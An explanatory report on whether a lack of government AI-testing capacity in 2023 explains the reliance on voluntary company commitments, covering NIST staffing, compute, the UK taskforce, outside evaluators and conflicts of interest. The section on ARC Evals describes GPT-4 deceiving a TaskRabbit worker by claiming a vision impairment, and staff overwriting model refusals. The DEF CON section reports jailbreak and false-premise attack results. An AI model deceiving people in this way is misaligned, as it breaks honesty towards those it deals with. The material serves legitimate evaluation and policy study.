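# Government technical capacity and voluntary AI commitments since 2023

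## The policy choices of 2023 and the capacity explanation

In 2023 governments had to decide how to respond to general-purpose AI models, a new kind of system that could write, program and answer questions across many fields. The US government's main answer was to ask developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, for voluntary commitments. These are public promises by a company to a government, and the promises themselves carry no penalty if the company breaks them. A common account of this choice, the capacity explanation, is that governments relied on promises because they could not test the models themselves, having too few experts, too little compute (the computing power used to train, run or test a model) and no assured access to the models.

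### From ChatGPT to the first pledges

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. By then, according to Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, ChatGPT's popularity had set off a race. Google had announced a chatbot, the Chinese company Baidu was working on one, and Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine. Later in March, Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to developing more advanced systems.

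Italy's data protection authority acted early, ordering OpenAI on March 30 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). The authority used its existing powers under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country.

The first steps in Washington were softer. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, and how to evaluate those systems and protect them from attack. The executives agreed to keep talking. In a fact sheet the same day, the White House (2023) announced $140 million for research institutes and a public test of several companies' models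 at a hacker conference. It also noted that four federal agencies had just pledged to use their existing legal powers against harms from AI. On July 21 seven companies made public pledges to the White House. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his government would build its own testing body before it wrote new rules.

### What it takes to test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) names four things worth testing: whether a model helps people commit cybercrime or obtain weapons, whether it harms society through bias or manipulation, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it has abilities that could lead humans to lose control of it, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. In the part of this work called red-teaming, testers look for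 weaknesses by trying to make the model fail or cause harm, for instance by persuading it to ignore its safeguards. Testers learn more when the model fails than when it passes, since a cleverer attempt might still have succeeded. The government accepted this and did not expect its institute to certify any system as safe.

A tester's options depend on who holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023) describes the weights as a software file containing billions to trillions of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. When Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, a version without some of the safeguards was online within a day. Anyone can test an open-weight model like this without asking the developer.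 But most of the leading companies kept their weights to themselves, so outsiders needed their consent to examine a model before its release.

A developer that agrees to outside testing can grant a lot of access or very little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester examine the whole system, including its internal activity, and retrain it. Testers with shallower access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The information the developer shares about training data, safeguards and its own results matters as much as the level of access,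 and so does the time allowed, which can be a few days or more than twenty working days. A tester without pre-deployment access, meaning use of the model before its public release, has to work with the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and by then any harm may have begun.

### Technical capacity and legal authority

A government's technical capacity is its own ability to test AI models. This requires expert staff, compute and access to the models, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. Without access, experts can do little more than read what the developer chooses to publish, and access is not much use without experts because drawing out what a model can do takes skill. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argued before ChatGPT's release that institutions governing AI need both people and technical infrastructure in-house, so that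 officials can check claims without relying too heavily on third parties.

A government can have legal authority over a company, meaning the power in law to require something of it, with little or no technical capacity. In the Italian case, the regulator objected that OpenAI gave people no notice about the use of their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about people and did not check users' ages. A lawyer who knew the privacy law and had a ChatGPT account could probably have established most of this. Ministers set up the British institute, by contrast, to test the most advanced models, but wrote that it was not a regulator and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

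The legal scholars and computer scientists Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, draw a related distinction. For any proposed rule, they ask whether the necessary technique exists and, separately, whether the executive branch has the institutional capacity to apply it. They mostly set aside whether Congress would pass the rule. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier models for misuse or safety (Clark 2023, *AI Safety and Corporate Power*). If he was right, some of what governments could not do in 2023 was impossible for anyone, and hiring would not have fixed that quickly. The companies still had an advantage in information, as Clark acknowledged. But the field's lack of a science of testing is a different problem from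 the government's lag behind the companies, which is the only one of the two that counts as a shortage of capacity in the sense used here.

### Five courses of action

A government could wait, ask for promises, require reports, require tests or license developers. These options make very different demands on capacity and authority.

Waiting requires neither, but a government that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm, while one that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma.

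Governments can ask companies for promises without passing a new law. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes the White House pledges as industry self-regulation, enforced through reputation, contracts and pressure between the parties. A government needs little expertise to obtain a promise, but checking whether the company has kept it is harder, and a lack of technical capacity matters more at that stage. British ministers conceded in 2023 that neither governments nor any other outsiders could verify the results of the tests that companies ran on their own models.

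A reporting rule needs legal authority but little skill in testing. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, answered a White House request for ideas in 2023 with its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed requiring developers to report training runs above a set size. Another version would require companies to report harmful incidents, much as the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports on drug side effects. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) judged in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that incident reporting would take relatively few technical and institutional resources.

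Compulsory testing is more demanding. Officials who run the tests themselves need staff, compute and access all at once, and Guha and Lawrence found in their longer 2024 article that no federal agency was well placed or resourced to audit AI systems. The government could instead order developers to hire outside auditors, but it would then depend on the auditors' independence and accuracy, which are hard to ensure.

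Licensing goes furthest, since it requires companies to get approval before they develop or deploy a model. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended it to the Senate, and Senators Lindsey Graham, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley all backed versions of it. Guha and colleagues argued that licensing would require a dedicated agency, criteria for who qualifies and standards for testing before release, which would take months or years to set up. They also noted that the established companies that favoured licensing might gain from it, because it would burden smaller competitors more.

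### A strong form and a weak form

The reasoning behind the capacity explanation was already public before the White House secured its first pledge. In April 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that government would respond clumsily if it stepped in then, because hardly anyone who worked there understood the technology. Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, reported that Schmidt wanted industry to act first, through voluntary guidelines. A month later Schmidt went further, saying that no one outside the industry knew enough to say what the limits should be and that he preferred an agreement among the key players (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*).

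This was advice about what governments ought to do, whereas the capacity explanation is a claim about why they acted as they did. Either could be right without the other. Later writers have also mostly given advice. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) defends self-regulation by citing government's lack of expertise, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites fixed pay scales and slow hiring in favour of private governing bodies. Neither argument establishes why officials acted as they did in 2023.

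The capacity explanation has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form holds that governments had no alternative to voluntary commitments except waiting, because every binding measure worth having needed expertise, compute or access that they lacked. The weak form holds that limited capacity made voluntary commitments more attractive. On this view, binding rules were possible but would have been slower to write and easier to get wrong, while voluntary commitments could draw on the knowledge the companies already had.

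The strong form fails if there was even one useful binding measure that a government could have run with the staff it had. Reporting rules are the obvious candidate. Another is a rule that relies on outside expertise. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, agreed that legislatures and regulators suffer from a "technical deficit", but proposed that governments license private regulators and compel AI companies to buy their services. A defender of the strong form can fairly answer that officials would still need expertise to judge whether a private regulator was any good, though overseeing testers presumably takes less expertise than doing all the testing.

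By contrast, the weak form is almost impossible to disprove. Few people doubt that governments were short of AI experts, and a shortage of experts nearly always makes it more tempting to leave a job to those who have them. The weak form explains something only if officials knew about the shortage and chose differently because of it.

### Rival explanations

Five other explanations compete with this one:

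- There was no statute: Scharre and colleagues observed in July 2023 that going beyond nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks would take an act of Congress.
- There was no time, since a licensing agency could take years to build and new models were arriving within months.
- The pledges were a planned bridge to law, to hold the ground while the administration prepared an executive order and sought legislation, although Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, wondered whether they might end up as a "blocker" to regulation instead.
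- Officials feared that binding rules would slow a valuable industry or help China to catch up.
- The companies shaped the outcome, a suspicion close to that of the linguist Emily Bender, who told Tech Brew (2023) that government should regulate in the public interest and not compromise with companies.

Most of these are compatible with each other and with the weak form. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) gave two reasons within a few sentences for not rushing to regulate: a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and the difficulty of writing sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". The speech does not establish which reason was decisive, or whether either would have been enough alone.

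The American case presents a similar difficulty. If the White House lacked both a statute and the experts to enforce one, either lack alone might have ruled out a licensing scheme, in which case more experts would have changed nothing. The explanations also partly overlap. A well-staffed agency drafts rules faster, so some of what looks like a shortage of time may be a shortage of people.

### Four predictions

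If the capacity explanation is right, four things should hold.

1. Officials should cite their own inability. Those who chose promises because they could not test models ought to have said so somewhere, at the time or afterwards. Public statements are imperfect evidence, since a politician can plead ignorance to cover reluctance, or keep quiet about it out of embarrassment. Internal papers and later recollections would count for more.

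2. Measures that need little expertise should still have been possible. A government short of experts but not of legal authority could have required companies to report large training runs or serious incidents. If it asked only for promises even there, then something other than capacity was in the way.

3. Other governments with thin capacity should also have chosen promises. They faced the same models from the same few companies, but under different laws and with different politics. If some of them were equally short of experts and wrote binding rules anyway, the strong form is in serious trouble.

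4. Binding rules should follow once capacity grows. The order matters: a government should first acquire the ability to test models and then start to require things of their developers. Rules alone would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because anyone who regards the pledges as a planned bridge to law expects rules as well. It would be more telling if a government built up its capacity and still relied on promises, or passed binding rules while its capacity stayed thin.

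## Staff, compute and model access inside government in early 2023

The capacity explanation holds only if governments were short of technical capacity, and one British official published a count of his department's frontier AI researchers. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June 2023 of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the UK institute later that year. The team was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had roughly 1,500 civil servants. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that the department employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field.

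The figure covers one department and a narrow speciality, so it leaves out the intelligence agencies, the defence ministry and officials who knew older kinds of machine learning. Hogarth also modelled the reports on a start-up's updates to its investors, in which a low starting point makes progress look greater. Even so, a department with one such researcher could not have tested GPT-4 by itself.

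### Staff in Washington

The nearest American equivalent is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory and later the home of the US institute. In its March 2022 budget request, NIST (2022) listed 22 positions and $30.4 million for its AI programme, and asked for 16 more positions and another $15 million. Its quantum programme had 60 positions and its cybersecurity programme had 113. The AI staff worked on standards, performance measurement and problems such as bias in facial recognition, so at most 22 people could have been testing language models.

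NIST does not seem to have gained the extra staff. In April 2023 the AI developer Anthropic reviewed five years of NIST's budget papers and found that the AI headcount had been flat since the start of 2022. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), the last staffing request met in full was for fiscal 2020. The company urged Congress to fund 22 more positions, which would have doubled the AI staff. The trend it reported is approximate because NIST combined AI with other programmes in some years, and Anthropic stood to benefit commercially from the public confidence it expected government testing to create. However, its starting figure matches NIST's own.

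NIST's plans for the following year were modest. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023), dated the month of GPT-4's release, requested $5 million more for AI. This was part of a $20 million package that also covered quantum science, biotechnology and wireless communications, and only four of the package's 43 new posts were for computer scientists. NIST expected the money to let it use new AI testbeds to evaluate one benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, in 2024 and ten in 2028, and expected to evaluate none without it. A year later NIST (2024) still counted only 28 AI positions.

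Other federal agencies were struggling with much simpler AI duties. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) searched public documents in autumn 2022 for evidence that agencies had carried out two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements, though they may have missed work that agencies kept private. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably owed a plan for their regulatory work on AI had not produced one, and roughly half had not published a list of their AI uses. The researchers blamed a lack of expertise, committed leaders and "sheer personnel", made worse by vague instructions.

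This finding is only indirect evidence about testing. Listing the AI an agency already uses takes hardly any machine learning skill, so an agency that fails to do it has a problem with administration or priorities as well as expertise. The finding makes it more plausible that agencies would have struggled with any new AI duty, even a reporting rule. But if so, the cause was a general weakness that a few dozen model testers would not have fixed.

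### Eric Schmidt's remark

Eric Schmidt made the best-known statement of the shortage in the May 2023 interview on NBC's *Meet the Press* in which he called for an agreement among the key companies. Futurism quotes him as saying, about where to set limits on AI, that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". As Hetzner noted, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 recommended that the country spend $40 billion on the technology as a "modest down payment".

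Schmidt's remark was an exaggeration as a claim about everyone in government, and he offered no count to support it, but it was nearly true of Hogarth's department when it came to frontier models. Hogarth quoted it in the September report as a fair picture of what the state could do, and added that this had to change if society was to cope with the pace of progress. Schmidt had concluded that the companies should define the boundaries, while Hogarth wanted to hire people who could check the companies' work.

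Hogarth's report partly supports the prediction that officials would cite their own inability. Hogarth, an official, openly admitted the shortage within months of the events. However, he was using it to justify recruitment, and his admission does not establish that ministers or the White House chose voluntary commitments because of it.

### The pay gap

Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs in 2020 joined government, while 60 percent took jobs in industry and 24 percent in universities.

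Pay is an obvious reason. In its March 2023 request, NIST budgeted between $94,199 and $155,700 a year for each new computer scientist. According to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), a profile from that September, the world's leading machine learning researchers could earn several million dollars. A researcher earning $2 million would have made about thirteen times NIST's top figure. The typical gap was smaller, because this compares the industry's top researchers with ordinary federal scientists, but a testing team needs at least some people whom the leading companies would also want to hire.

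Hogarth gave two different accounts of how much this mattered. He told TIME that neither his budget nor competition from technology companies had been a barrier, because a community of researchers had been waiting to do this kind of public service and many would accept a significant pay cut. Seven weeks later, in the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he wrote that the team's hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join. "We can't compete on compensation," he wrote, "but we can compete on mission." He added that the top companies attracted researchers with their prestige and the chance to learn there, as well as with money.

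Both accounts may be accurate. The first recruits were presumably the people most willing to take a pay cut, and later recruits would have been harder to find. After eleven weeks, the taskforce's researchers had over 50 years of combined frontier AI experience, up from Rajkumar's three. The pay gap slowed hiring but did not prevent it, at least for a team with the prime minister's backing.

### Compute for training and compute for testing

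Hogarth told TIME that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run and that his taskforce could not compete with that. He thought it could still contribute to safety research, which was "much less capital-intensive".

By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Running the finished model takes about 2 × N operations for each token it reads or writes, so a test that uses T tokens takes about 2 × N × T. The test therefore needs about T ÷ (3 × D) times as many operations as training.

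If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, and testers set it 100,000 tasks of 10,000 tokens each (1 billion tokens in all), the tests would use one part in 30,000 of the computing used for training. If training cost $100 million, the computing for the tests would cost about $3,300. Chips usually do less useful work per hour when they answer questions than when they train a model, so a safer estimate is ten times as much, or $33,000. That is about a fifth of a year's pay for one of NIST's senior computer scientists. A programme of tests a hundred times larger would cost $3.3 million, under 3 percent of the £100 million ($126 million) that the British government had put into the taskforce. The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for testing to cost nearly as much as training.

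Testers who hold the weights themselves need more equipment. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Loading it would fill 25 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips, a standard processor for AI work at the time. Retraining every weight by ordinary methods takes about eight times as much memory, or some 200 chips, although methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less.

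The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), from a panel led by the Cambridge professor and Google vice president Zoubin Ghahramani, reported in March that the country's researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100 chips. The public systems that contained such chips were full or oversubscribed. Britain had 1.3 percent of the world's computing capacity and no machine among the world's 25 most powerful. The panel focused mainly on universities and businesses, and found it hard to gather evidence on public bodies' use of compute.

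American national laboratories were far better equipped. The table compares their machines with other public and private holdings. The figure for Frontier, a US Department of Energy supercomputer, is from the *UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023), and the others are from Ghahramani's review.

| Holder | AI chips |
|---|---|
| UK researchers, all public systems | Fewer than 1,000 A100s |
| Perlmutter (US) | 6,000 A100s |
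| OpenAI, 2020 | 10,000, on Microsoft's cloud |
| Leonardo (EU) | 14,000 A100s |
| Meta, 2022 | 21,400 A100s |
| Frontier (US) | 37,888, made by AMD |

The counts are only roughly comparable, since the chips differ and scientists in every field shared the public machines. Anthropic had suggested that the US public sector would need about 100,000 top chips to be truly competitive with private laboratories. But that is a standard for building frontier models, which a government doesn't have to meet to test them.

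Compute therefore limited only some kinds of testing, mainly in Britain. A team that prompts a model through the developer's interface uses the developer's chips and needs almost none of its own. It would need its own machines to retrain a large model or to study its internal activity at scale. In his October report, Hogarth complained of a "compute divide" between industry and everyone else, citing large-scale interpretability experiments, in which researchers examine a model's inner workings. Such experiments also require the model's weights, and neither government had announced that it held the weights of any leading closed model.

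### What each kind of access allows

Officials, like anyone else with an account, can test a model once it is on sale. They can measure how often it makes mistakes, whether it treats groups of people differently and how easily a cleverly worded request gets past its safeguards. But if the model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The developer may also change the product between tests, which makes results hard to repeat. Every question passes through the company's computers, so officials cannot safely ask one that is itself secret.

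A developer can remove much of the ambiguity about refusals by giving testers a version of the model without safeguards. That version's answer to the pathogen question is better evidence of what information the underlying model contains, and so of what a determined user could extract by defeating the public product's safeguards. Testers can also give both versions the same tasks to measure how effective the safeguards are.

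Testers who hold a model's weights can run it on their own secure machines without revealing secret questions, and can repeat a test under identical conditions. They can also retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, or to find out how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. But they have to protect the weights. As TIME explained, companies guard their weights partly as trade secrets and partly because they fear what would happen if the most powerful models spread.

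Before the summer of 2023, both governments, like anyone else, could use the public products and download open-weight models, but the most capable models were not open-weight. In June, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. This could have meant anything from a few days with a finished product to access to a version without safeguards. When TIME asked two months later what sort of access the government had obtained, if any, Hogarth declined to give details. His September report described the promise as "deep model access", but at the end of October the taskforce was still working with the companies to secure it.

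A public test planned for a hacker conference in August 2023 was the closest Washington came to pre-release model access for government teams, but it did not provide that access.

### Expertise outside the civilian departments

Governments had much expertise that counts of civilian AI researchers leave out. Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires knowledge of weapons, and governments have weapons specialists and classified information that AI companies lack. AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, ran its own computers, and Ghahramani's panel said outsiders had little or no access to them. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. In the United States, the Energy Department's laboratories had the staff to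 run some of the world's largest computers. NIST had tested companies' facial recognition systems for years, and Anthropic proposed a programme for language models based on that one.

All this is evidence that governments had some relevant expertise. How much of it officials could have applied to language models in early 2023 is unclear, because intelligence agencies do not publish how many machine learning specialists they employ. The taskforce's recruitment and partnerships suggest that there was no large hidden reserve of these specialists. Although GCHQ's director sat on its board, the taskforce recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety nonprofits, and brought in outside partners even for cybersecurity. Governments probably had enough people who understood weapons and cyberattacks, but too few who could get a language model to display dangerous abilities.

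### The scarcest part

Model access was scarcer than staff or compute. A government could rent chips, and Britain put together a small research team in eleven weeks once its prime minister wanted one, but no government could buy the use of an unreleased model from a company that did not want to provide it. The United States and Britain differed more in staff and compute. The United States had plenty of large computers but few people assigned to test language models, whereas Britain was short of both until its taskforce began hiring. Even with access to a model's weights, a department with one frontier researcher could have done little with them in June 2023.

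The lack of a statute to compel access makes the capacity explanation harder to separate from its rivals, because the White House would have depended on the companies' consent however many experts it employed. The shortage of staff that officials faced in the spring of 2023 was partly the result of their own government's recent budgets. NIST had asked in March 2022 for 16 more AI positions, which by Anthropic's count it did not get, and a year later it asked for only $5 million more.

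## How governments used outside evaluators in 2023

Governments with too few testers could turn to outside evaluators, mostly nonprofits and security firms. This requires a skilled evaluator, someone to pay for the work, access to the developer's model, and agreement among all parties on who will see the results. The evaluator may miss a danger, the funder may steer the choice of tests, the developer may restrict or end access, and the public may get only the developer's account of the results.

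### ARC Evals and GPT-4

Later arrangements built on a private test of GPT-4, and OpenAI described no government role in it. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to examine the model in August 2022, seven months before its release, and gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access as part of that work. ARC is a nonprofit co-founded by Paul Christiano, who had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, was later renamed METR.

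According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust without human help. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

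ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune the model (retrain it on examples of the task), and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that no one could reliably judge the product until ARC had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

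*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is the team's own account. The team built four agents, one on the pre-release GPT-4, two on the released version and one on Anthropic's Claude, and set each 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The phishing task targeted a Harvard student who had agreed to take part. One agent wrote a personalised invitation from the university, but it had researched a different person with the same name. The models often refused to go on, so staff edited the refusals, for example replacing "I cannot complete this task" with a sentence announcing a plan. They did this ten times in the phishing run, for about 6 percent of the agent's actions.

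The team judged these agents far from able to survive and spread on their own. It also warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that fine-tuning the existing ones could produce much more capable agents. The tests are useful evidence about what GPT-4 could do with a particular set of tools in early 2023, but much weaker evidence about what someone with access to the model's weights could have done.

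METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. The document lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

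### The DEF CON exercise

The White House was more closely involved in a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. When it announced the event in May, it stressed the value of testing independent of both government and the developers. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran the contest with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The White House science office helped design the challenges, as its official Alan Mislove described in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023).

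According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI over two and a half days. Microsoft also took part. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible. Scale AI built the platform, which hid which model was which. Participants submitted a conversation when they believed they had succeeded, and judges decided whether they had. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were successful.

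Success varied widely between challenges, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*:

| Challenge: get the model to... | Successful submissions |
|---|---|
| Make a mathematical error | 76% |
| Describe a place that does not exist | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a law | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 40% |
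| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

People submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so these rates do not measure how often chatbots go wrong in ordinary use. They suggest that it was easier to get the models to state a falsehood than to make them break their own rules. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Starting from a false premise worked much better. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

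Judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a model that rated doctors above other professions. The judges could not agree on whether it had called some people more valuable than others or had only described the value of a job.

The companies kept considerable control over the results. CyberScoop reported that persuading them to take part had required the White House's involvement, and Sven Cattell, AI Village's founder, said the agreements with them were "more constraining than I'd like". The companies helped design the challenges and saw the final report before publication, and the organisers planned to give them the data to improve their models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's executive summary, which lists Google and Cohere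 among the authors' employers, though the authors said they had worked independently.

The published data did not identify which company's model produced each answer, so officials could learn only how chatbots as a group went wrong. That is little help in deciding whether a particular developer's model is safe enough. A fair ranking would have been difficult anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete products with extra filters. None of the 21 challenges dealt with biological or chemical weapons.

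### The British taskforce's partners

In Britain the government itself engaged the evaluators. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced its first partners in September 2023, and by the end of October it had 11:

- ARC Evals was to assess risks just beyond the abilities of current models before the government's AI summit in November. The taskforce also engaged Redwood Research, a safety research group, and RAND, a policy research organisation, on this agenda.
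- Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, worked on AI and cyberattacks. Its lead on the project, Heidy Khlaaf, had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex.
- The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, sent its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, on secondment to develop tests of models' social effects.
- The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, was to connect the taskforce with the wider scientific community.
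- Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty won contracts to study how AI could extend human capabilities, as reported in IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023).
- Apollo Research was to help the team understand how people might lose control of AI systems, according to Computer Weekly, while OpenMined built open-source tools for AI governance.

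The taskforce also drew on universities. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the summit.

A notice on the government website Contracts Finder (2023) records a four-week, £164,700 contract with Trail of Bits that started on July 24, six weeks after Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair. A second notice records a £406,100 contract running from September 18 to October 30. Both describe the work as developing evaluations of cyber capabilities, but the *Framework Award Form* for the September contract, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists the deliverable as an assessment of how the spread of such capabilities would affect national security. Some of the money therefore seems to have paid for analysing the threat as well as testing models.

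The taskforce paid outside evaluators for their skill but could not give them access to models, because it was still trying to secure that access in October. ARC Evals had its own partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was better placed to get model access than the government that had hired it.

### Shared staff and funders

The taskforce said that a "neutral third party" had to develop evaluations, or companies would be "marking their own homework". Critics doubted that the taskforce's partners and advisers were neutral. Christiano sat on its advisory board while ARC, which he had co-founded, was a partner. He had also worked for OpenAI, whose model ARC had tested.

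Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) traced further links, many of them through Open Philanthropy. This foundation is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. In 2017, the foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. He was also a technical adviser to the foundation and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who later advised ARC. The foundation also gave RAND $25 million, according to a hostile Daily Beast article, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

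Some of the ties were commercial. Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice chair, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two of DeepMind's founders. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he resigned as chair of a public research agency in September 2026 after taking a job at Anthropic. In the United States, Humane Intelligence, which led the design of the DEF CON challenges, also sold product reviews to AI companies.

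The best-documented safeguards concern Hogarth, who had investments in Anthropic, Stability AI and two smaller companies within the taskforce's scope. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and the two smaller companies at their June 2023 value, so that he would not gain from later events, and arranged not to profit personally from Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, one of the contractors, and agreed to stay out of procurement decisions where he had a financial interest. DSIT did not tell Byline Times how its conflict rules would apply to everyone else.

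These links could have caused bias, but they are not evidence that any evaluator softened a result. The ARC test is weak evidence to the contrary, since its published limitations made it hard for OpenAI to present GPT-4 as proven safe. Still, an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for its next test has a reason to avoid offending that developer, and outsiders would probably never learn of any criticism it left out.

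Evaluators with similar backgrounds may also choose similar things to test. Byline Times objected that the taskforce concentrated on future dangers at the expense of present harms. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favoured the risks that already preoccupied academics and AI firms. The criticism only partly applies to the British taskforce, which had the Collective Intelligence Project to work on social effects, and it does not apply to DEF CON, where most of the challenges concerned everyday errors, bias and privacy.

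### Whether anyone neutral could have done it

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that no neutral body had the skills. CyberScoop found that no industry existed that could red-team models at scale, and Cohere's head of safety told the publication that the practice was "super poorly defined" for language models. In a notice on Find a Tender, another government procurement site, the department justified the September contract by citing a "unique capability" of Trail of Bits. When it hired the firm again in January 2024, for £255,600, it stated on the same site that, for technical reasons, no one else could supply the service. These notices are weak evidence that no one else had the skills, because a department has to give a reason of that kind to avoid a competition. But Khlaaf and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, and a rule against hiring people with that background would have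 excluded some of the few who had done this work before.

The reply is a good defence of governments' choice of evaluators, but it does not explain why developers controlled access. A government with the necessary legal authority could have engaged the same people and required companies to give them access. Without that authority, officials relied on persuasion and on promises such as the external testing pledge that the White House had obtained in July.

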